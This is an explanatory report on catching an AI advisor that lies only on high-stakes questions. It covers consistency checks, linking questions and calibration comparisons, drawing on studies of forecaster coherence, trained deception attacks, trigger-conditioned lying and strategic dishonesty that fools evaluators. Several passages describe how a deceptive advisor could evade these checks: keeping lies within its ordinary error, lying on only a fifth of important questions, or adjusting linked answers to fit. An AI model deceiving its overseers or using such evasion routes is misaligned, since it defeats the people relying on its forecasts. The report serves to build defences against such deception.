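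The forecaster's mean squared error on negation was 0.047. The square root is about 0.22, so its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. For rival outcomes, the typical gap was 47 points. But along the chains, which test the same rule as the ministry's two questions, the average violation between neighbouring events was only 1.9 points. The typical negation gap was 28 points on questions from prediction markets and 13 on questions from statistical databases.

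Predicting an event and predicting its opposite are the same problem, but the forecaster did worse on the opposites, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the originals.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compared 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they showed each model 60 days of the stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events about the next day's return. They measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit per dollar staked that someone could make by betting against the model's answers. A profit of 0.002 means that moving each answer by no more than 0.2 percentage points would make the answers coherent.

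That was the average for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. For the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, it was about 20 points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could have distorted their accuracy scores.

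Potash (2026) tested seven newer models in *Latent Coherence*. In a typical problem, the model reads a news source's track record and estimates the probability that its latest report is true. In separate queries, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful, and how likely it is to be true if the source is careless. By the expected evidence rule, the first estimate must equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities that the source is careful or careless. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate contradictions that persist from those that depend on the phrasing.

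The table gives the results in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Mean gap | Variation between wordings | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
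| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The last column can exceed the first because it gives more weight to large gaps and is based on fewer questions. The persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

The two best models missed the rule by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. However, these problems were self-contained and had exact answers, unlike a ministry's questions about a bank. Even on these problems, the gaps grew when the records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers and the claim depended on several facts. On the hardest of these, Haiku's mean gap was 0.80. Longer reasoning did not help, and the two most coherent models wrote far less of it than any other model except Haiku.

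Potash also partly answers the objection that better models are simply better at everything. Within each of the seven models, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

### Contradictions that remain after asking again

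A ministry could reduce unintended contradictions that come from random noise by asking each question many times and averaging the answers. A deliberate lie would remain, because the advisor would presumably tell it every time. Averaging helps less when a system's answers barely vary. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five passes 95% of the time, so averaging removed little of its incoherence.

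Averaging helped more with the GPT-5.1 forecaster. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs, the squared error fell by 76% on negation but only 21% on rival outcomes. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the noise, so these figures imply that noise made up about 85% of the squared error on negation but less than a quarter on rival outcomes.

Systems with equally large contradictions can differ in how much of the contradiction is persistent. GLM and Gemini had the same mean gap in Potash's test, but Gemini's persistent gap was more than twice as large as GLM's. A tester can't correct for the persistent gap by measuring a model's usual bias and subtracting it, because in most of the models the gap varied from problem to problem, sometimes making the direct answer too high and sometimes too low.

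### Circumstances that raise the rate

Models contradict themselves much less when they can see their earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 ForecastBench scenarios, ten for each of three rules. When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of its scenarios. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model. The sample is small and none of the three models is among the newest, but the results suggest that the models could apply the rules and mostly failed because they couldn't see their other answers.

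This may also explain a more favourable result in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most models did very well on two consistency measures. Both measures compared probabilities for the possible outcomes of a single event, which are easier for a model to keep consistent if it considers them together.

Irrelevant remarks can make a model's answers less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person requesting the forecast to their questions for GPT-OSS-120B. A note that this person had invested about 10% of their savings in the company significantly increased incoherence. A note that the person had drunk coffee that morning also increased it, so the effect of the investment note may not have been a response to the stakes. The largest increases came from an expression of optimism and from an amateur's guess of 70%. A ministry comparing high-stakes questions with low-stakes ones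 should therefore give both the same amount of surrounding detail, or it may mistake the effect of extra text for a reaction to importance.

Important questions also tend to concern more distant events. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, its incoherence was between 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points, more than three times as high as for the next day's return. Incoherence was also higher on questions that linked two stocks or several days.

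### Making forecasters more consistent

Early attempts to reduce contradictions targeted one consistency rule at a time. When Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question together with its opposite, the rate of strong contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate between answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that uses GPT-4o mini to make forecasts. For each question, it generates a related one and gets the model's forecasts for both. It treats these forecasts as market prices and calculates where a bettor would move them to make the largest guaranteed profit. It then reports the original question's new price as its forecast. These forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording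 of that. The program pairs each question with its next rewording, so it forecasts about 55% for the first and 65% for the second, even though they mean the same thing.

Applying the program repeatedly to its own output further reduced violations, especially of the negation rule. But it did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

Training on outcomes alone can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after such training. The model's arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, which Andrews cites as evidence that coherence can improve even when training does not target it. However, the change varied widely by rule, with violations of the consequence rule falling by 67% and violations of the negation rule rising by 46%.

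Penalising contradictions directly reduces them more. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), the original model had a median negation violation of 0.282. Training it to give accurate probabilities for statements and their denials reduced this to 0.118, and adding a penalty for arbitrage reduced it to 0.0015. The penalised model also judged facts more accurately than the original.

Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to reconcile the GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers. The model takes a group of related questions, along with the initial forecasts and their reasoning, and revises each probability. Training rewarded accuracy and consistency and discouraged large departures from the initial forecasts. The revised forecasts had a 9.3% better Brier score, and their consistency violations were 82% to 90% smaller, depending on the rule. The table compares this with other methods, with negative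 numbers showing improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of negation and rival outcomes | Change in violations along chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciling model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving answers toward their group's average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
| Moving answers toward 0% or 100% | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
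| Smallest change that removes every violation | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Telling GPT-5.1 to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction when told to, but its forecasts became less accurate. Removing parts of Yuan and colleagues' method also affected consistency and accuracy differently. Without the consistency objective, the Brier score improved as much as with the full method (9.7%), but violations of the consistency rules for negation and rival outcomes fell by only 52%. Without the forecaster's reasoning, these violations still fell by 82%, but the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come mainly from reading the reasoning.

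A model that reconciles an advisor's answers would remove deliberate contradictions along with unintended ones. A ministry that uses such a model should keep the original answers and run its consistency checks on them.

### How much one contradiction reveals

The more often honest advisors fail the consequence check, the less the ministry can conclude from a failure. Suppose a strategically divergent advisor's false answer would fail the check 80% of the time, and the ministry starts with odds of 1 to 9 that its able advisor is divergent. If an honest advisor fails 27% of the time, as o1-mini did on questions from forecasting sites, a failure is only about three times as likely from a divergent advisor as from an honest one. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise to about 1 to 3, so the advisor is still probably honest. If an honest advisor fails only 1% of the time, the same failure raises the odds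 that the advisor is divergent to about 9 to 1.

If honest systems contradicted themselves less often, each contradiction would be much stronger evidence of deception, provided that deceptive systems did not also learn to avoid contradictions. The size of a contradiction also matters. The ministry's answers of 15% and 5% differ by 1.2 in log-odds, which is at least ten times the average gap for GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. However, Potash measured those gaps with a different rule and on easier problems.

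The ministry cannot use a rate from these experiments, because the rates vary with the model, the rule, the subject and stray remarks in the question. It would have to measure its own advisor on comparable questions that give it no reason to lie. It should also avoid counting the same error repeatedly. If the advisor has an innocent but persistent misconception about the bank, ten rewordings of the question may produce ten contradictions that together are hardly stronger evidence of lying than one.

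## Tying a high-stakes question to low-stakes ones

To catch an advisor that lies only when the stakes are high, testers need a set of questions that includes one it would lie about and others it would answer honestly. A contradiction between two routine answers is no sign of strategic divergence, because the advisor had no reason to lie in either. Testers can build a suitable set with linking questions, which are low-stakes questions whose answers limit, by logic or probability, what the answer to a high-stakes question can be. The junior analyst's routine question about the bank happened to be a linking question.

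A constructed example shows how much each link can reveal. An electricity authority will install a new control system across the national grid if the chance of a serious failure in the first year (event Q) is below 20%. The advisor believes that P(Q) is 0.60, but it wants the authority to install the system, so it reports 0.10. It also gives a probability of 0.5 to event A, a recall of one component during that year, and believes that Q has a 0.9 chance if the recall happens and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. The example assumes that the advisor answers every low-stakes question honestly, although a cleverer one would adjust those answers to fit the lie.

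### The same question with less resting on it

The simplest way to link the two is to ask the same question in a setting that hides its importance. Suppose an official asks for the forecast in a briefing for the energy minister. In another session, someone asks about the same system, year and definition of failure for a course on engineering risk. An honest advisor gives about the same number each time, but the advisor in the example answers 0.10 for the briefing and 0.60 for the course.

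*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) similarly defines a model as dishonest under pressure if its answer to a high-pressure version of a question contradicts its own belief about the facts. The paper measures this with parts of MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to say something they don't believe.

The comparison is fair only if both versions have the same right answer. If the minister's version describes the national grid and the course's version describes a small test network, the two systems may have different chances of failing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) faced this problem in *ContextAdapt* when they wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security. A professional may sometimes break a confidence to prevent serious harm, so a model that keeps a secret in a minor case and reveals it in a grave one may be following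 the rules. The researchers therefore kept both versions of each dilemma on the same side of any threshold where the right answer changes.

Across 12 models, the low-stakes and high-stakes versions still differed by an average of 10.3 points out of 100 on a measure of how well the recommended action matched professional standards. Naming the profession or changing the model's role had little effect. Nobody had trained these models to deceive, so a gap between the minister's answer and the course's answer does not by itself prove that an advisor is deceptive. The authority would also need to know how much the advisor's answers change with the stakes on decisions where it has no apparent preference.

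Testers could instead make a trivial question look important, but the advisor may realise that the stakes are invented. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet MASK's prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess who would write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. An advisor that recognises an invented emergency has no reason to lie about it. Hiding the importance of a real question avoids this problem, because the high-stakes version is the question the minister needs answered.

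The advisor should also get the same reasoning budget for both versions of the question. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) introduces a set of dilemmas in which honesty leads to larger and larger losses, and reports that models were more honest when they reasoned before answering, and that honesty rose with the length of the reasoning. If the authority gave the minister's question a longer reasoning budget than the course's question, it could not tell whether a difference between the answers came from the stakes or the budget.

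Each question needs its own session, since models contradict themselves far less when they can see their earlier answers. The authority should also turn off any memory that carries over between sessions, or the advisor could look up what it told the minister. But it should send all the questions on the same day, because news about the component may otherwise give an honest advisor a good reason to change its forecast.

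### How much room a lie has

Logical relatives of a question include its negation, events that imply it or follow from it, combinations with other events, and conditional versions. The advisor's answer to each one limits what it can report about Q without contradicting itself. The table shows these limits for the grid example.

| Honest linking answers | Reports on Q that fit them | Do the linking questions name the failure? |
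|---|---|---|
| Recall: 0.50 | 0 to 1 | No |
| Recall or failure, or both: 0.65 | 0 to 0.65 | Yes |
| Recall and failure: 0.45 | 0.45 to 1 | Yes |
| Recall: 0.50. Recall and failure: 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.95 | Yes |
| Recall: 0.50. Failure if there is a recall: 0.90. Failure if there is none: 0.30 | 0.60 only | Yes |
| No failure: 0.40 | 0.60 only | Yes |

The probability of a recall does not by itself constrain the probability that the system will fail. A 0.5 chance of a recall is compatible with a system that never fails and with one that certainly will. The authority learns about the risk of failure only if it also asks how the recall and the failure are related.

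The advisor's honest answer for "recall and failure" is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A failure occurs whenever both occur, so P(Q) must be at least 0.45. The answer about the recall alone also lets us calculate the chance of a recall without a failure, which is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, so P(Q) is at most 0.95.

The expected-evidence rule leaves no room at all:

P(Q) = P(Q given A) × P(A) + P(Q given not A) × P(not A) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

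The negation is just as strict and needs only one extra question. An advisor that honestly gives "no serious failure" a probability of 0.40 has implied that failure has a probability of 0.60. Its reported 0.10 contradicts this, and the formula for the arbitrage metric gives the size of the violation:

V = −2 log(√(0.10 × 0.60) + √(0.90 × 0.40)) ≈ 0.34

This violation is 34 times the threshold of 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues use. The 0.45 for "recall and failure" also reveals the lie, but the violation is smaller, at about 0.18.

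These limits show how large a lie can be before it produces a contradiction. If "recall and failure" is the only link, the advisor can report 0.45 instead of 0.60 and remain coherent. That lie of 15 percentage points cannot achieve the advisor's aim, because the authority installs the system only if the figure is below 0.20. A linking question therefore only has to rule out the answers that would change the decision, even if it leaves the exact answer undetermined.

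In practice, random error gives the advisor more room to lie. With the threshold at 0.01, an advisor that honestly gives "no failure" 0.40 could report almost any probability of failure between 0.50 and 0.60 and still pass. If the sum of its two answers were typically off from 100% by about 22 points, as with Yuan and colleagues' forecaster, even a report of 0.38 would not stand out. That would still be too high to get the system installed. But if the advisor's real estimate were 0.30, it could report 0.15 and change the decision with a lie smaller than its ordinary errors.

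### Pilots and other loose relatives

Some low-stakes questions are relevant to Q without being logically connected to it. The authority might plan a two-month pilot of the control system in one town and ask how likely the pilot is to have serious problems. It might also ask whether the same system will fail in another country, or how often the supplier's other products break down.

Suppose the advisor gives the pilot a 0.50 chance of serious trouble and the national system a 0.10 chance of failure. These answers are compatible, because engineers may fix whatever the pilot reveals, or the national grid may have backup equipment that the town lacks. To judge the gap, the authority needs to know how far apart honest forecasts of this kind usually are. If a record of earlier projects showed that the difference between the two forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points, this 40-point gap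 would be two standard deviations, which honest forecasts would exceed only about 5% of the time. A gap of 20 points would be unremarkable. Few authorities will have such a record for a new kind of system.

Fluri and colleagues note that testers could use looser rules like this one to find more possible errors, and have a person examine each one. For the grid, an engineer would ask the advisor why the pilot is so much riskier than the national system and judge whether its reasons are sound.

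### Tight links are easy to recognise

The last column of the table shows a problem for the whole method. Every question that limits the advisor's report on Q also mentions a serious failure of the new grid control system, so an advisor that recognises the subject as important can give false answers to those questions too. The pilot question is easier to pass off as routine, but it hardly limits the report.

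Language models can recognise high-stakes text fairly well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, to pick out conversations that could lead to serious harm. On the development data, their best classifier scored a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one more than 95% of the time, so information about the stakes was present inside the model as it read the text. Catching almost every high-stakes conversation without false alarms is harder. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the classifier caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model used for comparison caught 55%. An advisor that judged stakes no better than this, and was equally careful not to lie on small questions, would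 miss about half of its chances to lie on important ones. A newer model that can reason about who is asking, and why, presumably does better.

The authority can break Q into pieces that look less important. For example, it could ask in twelve separate sessions how likely the first serious failure is to fall in January, in February and so on. The months don't overlap, so the honest answers add up to 0.60 and average only 0.05 each. But small errors also add up, so an honest advisor that puts every month 2 percentage points too high will reach a total of 0.84. Yuan and colleagues' forecaster typically made even larger errors of this kind on sets of rival outcomes.

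Another approach is to show the advisor its own answer in a new session and ask how likely that answer is to be right. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidently Deceptive* with open models that had given deceptive answers to factual questions and dilemmas. The models had rated these answers as unlikely to be true when they gave them, and they still did in the new session, which left out the instruction behind the original answer. The original ratings separated deceptive from honest answers with a score of up to 0.99 when the model was told to give a false answer and up to 0.89 when it was not. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

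The method was less reliable with models trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as probably true. The grid may have the same weakness, because the new session still has to contain the question. If the question itself triggers the lie, the trigger will be present again when the advisor rates its answer.

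### Comparing violation rates across stakes

Honest advisors contradict themselves too, so the authority needs a comparison. It can write crossing sets, which each combine a high-stakes question with low-stakes questions linked to it, and matched sets, which each apply the same rule to low-stakes questions only. The matched sets should have subjects of similar difficulty, equally distant dates and equally long wording. If honest error causes all the violations, the two groups should have similar violation rates. An advisor that lies on the high-stakes questions but not on the linked ones will violate the rule more often in the crossing sets.

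How many sets this takes depends on both rates. Let b be the violation rate in the matched sets and c the rate in the crossing sets. A common standard is a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when they are b and c. The number of sets needed in each group is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b(1 − b) + c(1 − c)] / (c − b)²

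Here 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The table gives some results.

| Violation rate in matched sets | Violation rate in crossing sets | Sets needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 373 |
| 55% | 75% | 86 |
| 55% | 95% | about 15 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 25% | 47 |

A background rate of 55% is close to what Paleka and colleagues measured for o1-mini on negation. With a more coherent advisor, whose background rate was 5%, detecting a 20-point rise would take 47 sets per group instead of 86. The size of the lie matters more than the background rate. Lies as large as the one about the grid would cause violations in almost every negation set, and about 15 sets per group might be enough to reveal them, though the formula is only rough for such small samples. Comparing the average size of the violations would usually take fewer sets than counting them, because counting gives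 a violation of 0.34 the same weight as one of 0.011.

The crossing sets could also have a higher violation rate because important questions may be harder. A third group of sets, in which every question is high-stakes, can help test this. For the grid, the official would ask about failure in one briefing for the minister and about no failure in another. If difficulty causes the extra violations, these sets should have at least as many as the crossing sets. But an advisor that lies consistently might tell the minister 0.10 for failure and 0.90 for no failure. The high-stakes sets would then be consistent while the crossing sets were not, and difficulty alone would not easily produce that pattern.

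### When there is only one decisive question

The sample sizes in the table assume that each set of questions is a separate piece of evidence. The authority, however, is making one decision about one system. It could easily generate 86 sets of questions around Q, but every set would contain the same report of 0.10. If that number is wrong for an innocent reason, all the sets may fail together.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such overlap. If the average correlation between the results of m sets is ρ, the sets carry about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent sets. The 86 sets are therefore equivalent to about nine independent sets if ρ is 0.1, and about two if ρ is 0.5. Adding more sets barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten in the first case and two in the second.

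It is better to treat the whole group of sets around Q as one observation. The authority can choose 19 low-stakes questions that resemble Q, build the same links around each, and add up the violations for Q and for each of the others. If the advisor treats Q like the others, Q has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest total, which gives a test at the 5% level. A test at the 1% level needs 99 comparison questions. The questions must be well matched, however, because one that is harder than the others will often have the largest total.

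An authority with several important decisions to make can also check the direction of the gaps. Honest gaps went in both directions in most of the models that Potash tested, whereas an advisor with an aim would shift its answers toward the decisions it favours. If honest gaps are equally likely to go either way, the gaps on six unrelated decisions would all lean toward approval, or all toward rejection, only about 3% of the time.

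### Which answer is the false one?

The authority cannot tell from a contradiction, even a very clear one, which of the two answers the advisor believes. Smith and colleagues regard this as a general difficulty with language models. It is easy to catch a model asserting something and then its opposite, but hard to say which assertion it really believes if all it does is talk.

If several links, such as the negation, the expected-evidence rule and the disguised version of the question, all imply 0.60, the simplest explanation is that 0.10 is wrong. But the low-stakes answers may share a mistake. Perhaps they all rely on an old report about a faulty component, and the advisor looked further only when the question seemed important, and found that the manufacturer had replaced the component. In that case, the low-stakes answers would be wrong. The authority should therefore not simply replace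 0.10 with 0.60. It can ask for the evidence behind both numbers and have engineers check it.

Smith and colleagues suggest that actions would be better evidence, since the most convincing proof of deceit is an action that contradicts what someone claims to believe. Suppose the authority also uses the advisor to order spare parts and schedule repair crews. If the advisor tells the minister that a failure is unlikely while preparing for one, that would be harder to explain as a mistake.

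### Why nobody has validated the test

No published experiment appears to have trained an advisor to answer unimportant questions honestly and important ones falsely, and then tried to catch it with linking questions. The closest work uses triggers other than the importance of the question. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, trained models on 1,500 trivia questions in five subjects, with misleading answers in only one. After training, GPT-4o gave false answers to 65% of the questions in that subject that it could previously answer correctly, and to only 3% in the others. A user who checked only the other four subjects would have trusted it.

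Vaugrante and colleagues also tested whether models they had told to deceive would keep up the deception when asked a follow-up question later in the same conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B gave a second false answer less than 9% of the time. OpenAI's o1 gave one 91% of the time, and three quarters of those answers were consistent with the original lie. Linking questions would therefore expose the first two models much more easily than o1. The researchers did not run this test on models trained to deceive, which they left for later work.

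*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that give selectively false answers without being set up to do so. Some models respond to a dangerous request with instructions that sound harmful but contain deliberate errors. Among the tools the researchers tried, these answers fooled every one that judged only the text. Asking a related question about ordinary chemistry might expose the errors, but the researchers did not test this.

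A planted advisor would be fairly easy to make, but Smith and colleagues explain why catching it would prove little. They distinguish strategic deception, which aims to make someone believe something false, from a conditioned response. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. An advisor trained to understate risks whenever a minister asks might be the same. It would have no reason to adjust "recall and failure" to match its false 0.10, so linking questions would catch it. A strategic advisor might make that adjustment, so the experiment would make the test look better than it is.

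Training or prompting can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its identity. If training convinced an advisor that new control systems rarely fail, all its answers about the grid would shift together. The consistency checks would find no inconsistency, which would be the correct result because the advisor would be mistaken but not dishonest. An experimenter who had labelled the advisor a liar would wrongly count this as a failure of the test.

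Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to solve this problem for lie detectors. They surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to misbehave and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models that reveal their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. Some of these do badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language. A translated question has the same answer as the original, so it would be an ideal linking question for these models, but the paper tested lie detectors, not consistency checks.

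Detectors that use the models' internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Their median accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A detector that used the written reasoning reached 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs appear there. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model is lying already requires a way to detect the lie, so the collection of models proven to lie leaves out those whose lies nobody can yet detect.

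Linking questions avoid part of this difficulty because they test whether an advisor's answers to important questions fit its other answers, which is a fact about its behaviour. Smith and colleagues mention that researchers could set beliefs aside and measure only how behaviour changes with circumstances, although they would not call the result a deception detector. The authority can also measure how sensitive its test is without training an advisor to lie. It can collect answers to questions where the advisor has no reason to lie, replace some of them with false numbers, such as 0.10 instead of 0.60, and count how often the test raises an alarm. This would show how well the test catches an advisor that lies about Q and leaves its other answers alone, but not how often a real strategic advisor would make that mistake.

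## Comparing calibration and accuracy at low and high stakes

Linking questions test an advisor's answers against one another. Once enough of its forecasts have resolved, people can also test them against the facts. The simplest method is to score the resolved forecasts, sort them by stakes, and see whether the advisor did worse when more depended on its answer. This suits a finance ministry that makes several important decisions a year better than an electricity authority that has a single decision to make about its grid.

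### Who rates the stakes, and when

The people making a decision should rate its stakes, since they know what depends on the answer. They should do this before they see the forecast, because knowing the outcome distorts the rating. If the advisor gave a bank a 5% chance of failing and the bank then failed, the question will seem important afterwards. Rating stakes at that point would fill the high-stakes group with the advisor's worst mistakes.

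Raters will sometimes disagree about which questions are high-stakes. When McKenzie and colleagues rated the stakes of text samples from 1 to 10 and split the scale in the middle, two people agreed on about 78% of samples, and a person and GPT-4o agreed on about 87%. Wrong labels make a real gap look smaller. Suppose events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time at low stakes but only 65% of the time at high stakes. If a fifth of the forecasts labelled high-stakes are really low-stakes, the ministry will see 68% instead of 65%, and will need about 50% more forecasts to detect the gap. McKenzie and colleagues dropped samples with scores from 4 to 7, and the ministry could leave out its middling questions too.

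The advisor should not see the ratings, but a question's wording often reveals its stakes anyway. On six collections of text unlike their training data, McKenzie and colleagues' classifiers still picked out the high-stakes sample in a pair about 92% of the time, and 89% with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their best classifier made some crude errors, such as rating a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes and giving harmful requests lower scores when they followed an innocent one about travel. A model may also contain information about the stakes without using it in its answers.

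A harder problem is that officials can only rate how much a decision matters to them. A question they consider routine, such as which company will supply next year's computers, might matter a great deal to the advisor's aims. McKenzie and colleagues propose, as future work, looking for situations that are high-stakes for the AI system itself. Until someone can do that, an advisor's lies about such questions will count as low-stakes errors and make the comparison less sensitive.

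### A calibration table and a regression

The table shows an invented record of 620 resolved forecasts at the ministry. For simplicity, the advisor answers only 20%, 50% or 80%.

| Forecast | Events at low stakes | Share | Events at high stakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 of 200 | 20% | 14 of 40 | 35% |
| 50% | 50 of 100 | 50% | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 80% | 160 of 200 | 80% | 39 of 60 | 65% |

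The advisor is perfectly calibrated at low stakes and overconfident at high stakes. Its Brier score is 0.178 at low stakes and 0.25 at high stakes, where it does no better than answering 50% every time.

The ministry should look at calibration as well as the Brier score. An honest advisor that knows less about important questions will have a worse Brier score on them, but it can stay calibrated by giving less extreme probabilities, such as 65% instead of 80%. Forecasters with similar Brier scores can also differ in calibration. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with five scoring rules as rewards and found clearer differences in calibration than in Brier scores.

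A logistic regression uses all the forecasts at once. It predicts the log-odds of an event from the log-odds of the forecast, x, and from the stakes, S, which is 1 for a high-stakes question and 0 for a low-stakes one:

log-odds(event) = a + b × x + c × S + d × S × x

For an advisor calibrated at both levels, b is 1 and the other three numbers are 0. If c is positive, high-stakes events happen more often than one would expect from the advisor's low-stakes record. If d is negative, its high-stakes forecasts are more overconfident than its low-stakes ones. In the ministry's record, c is 0 and d is −0.55, which is about three times its standard error of 0.18 and would rarely arise by chance alone.

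Ordinary overconfidence would produce a negative d, and so would deception if the advisor pushed some forecasts up and others down depending on which decision it favoured. As with linked answers, the direction of the errors helps to distinguish the two. The ministry can record in advance which way each forecast would have to move to favour the decision it suspects the advisor wants, then add this direction to the regression.

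### How many resolved forecasts the comparison needs

Suppose a long record has established that events given 80% happen 80% of the time at low stakes, and the ministry wants to know whether the same is true at high stakes. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the true share is 65%. The test is one-sided, because the ministry is only looking for events that happen too seldom. The number of resolved high-stakes forecasts it needs is about

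n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50

The one-sided test uses 1.645 instead of the 1.96 in the formula for linking questions. With 50 forecasts, the ministry would expect 40 events and could raise the alarm at 35 or fewer. The chance of a false alarm would then be 6% and the chance of detection 81%. Without a long record, the ministry would have to estimate both shares from groups of equal size, and would need a little over 100 forecasts in each.

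| Share of 80% forecasts that come true at high stakes | Resolved high-stakes forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 418 |
| 70% | 109 |
| 65% | 50 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 50% | 13 |

Very large lies take fewer resolved forecasts to detect. If an advisor always reported 10% instead of 60%, as in the grid example, four would almost be enough. Two or more of the four events would have only a 5% chance of happening if the forecasts were sound, but an 82% chance if the real probability of each event was 60%.

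But a patient advisor might lie about only a few of the important questions. Suppose a fifth of its high-stakes forecasts of 80% are dishonest, and the events in that fifth happen half the time. Then 74% of all the events given an 80% chance will happen, and the ministry will need about 290 resolved forecasts to notice the difference. It won't notice at all if the advisor mixes honest and dishonest forecasts so that events still happen as often as predicted overall.

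### Innocent causes of a gap

Some gaps are due to chance. If 13 of 20 events forecast at 80% happen, the share is 65%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%, which includes 80%. The ministry should report the interval and combine the evidence from all its forecasts, as the regression does. It should also correct for overlap between forecasts, as with sets of linking questions. Sixty forecasts about ten crises, six for each, carry about as much information as 17 independent forecasts if the errors within a crisis have a correlation of 0.5.

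Harder questions are a more persistent problem, because AI forecasters do not always become less confident when they know less. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to forecasts of about 70%, where its accuracy dropped sharply. All the models it tested did notably better on political questions than on economic ones. If most of a ministry's routine questions were about votes in parliament and most of its important ones were about banks, a model with the same weakness would do worse on the important questions even if it had no intent to mislead. More information does not always help. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), adding news to the question improved accuracy in some fields but reduced it in others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

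Errors caused by difficulty can even look like lying. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, gave 16 models lists of who could contact whom and asked whether a message could get from one person to another. In the same conversation, they asked an easier question about part of the same chain. As the chains grew longer, most models more often got the hard question wrong and the easy one right. Concealing a known answer would produce this pattern, but so would guessing when a question is too hard, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also compared errors on equally difficult questions whose right answers were yes and no, to see whether the errors favored one answer.

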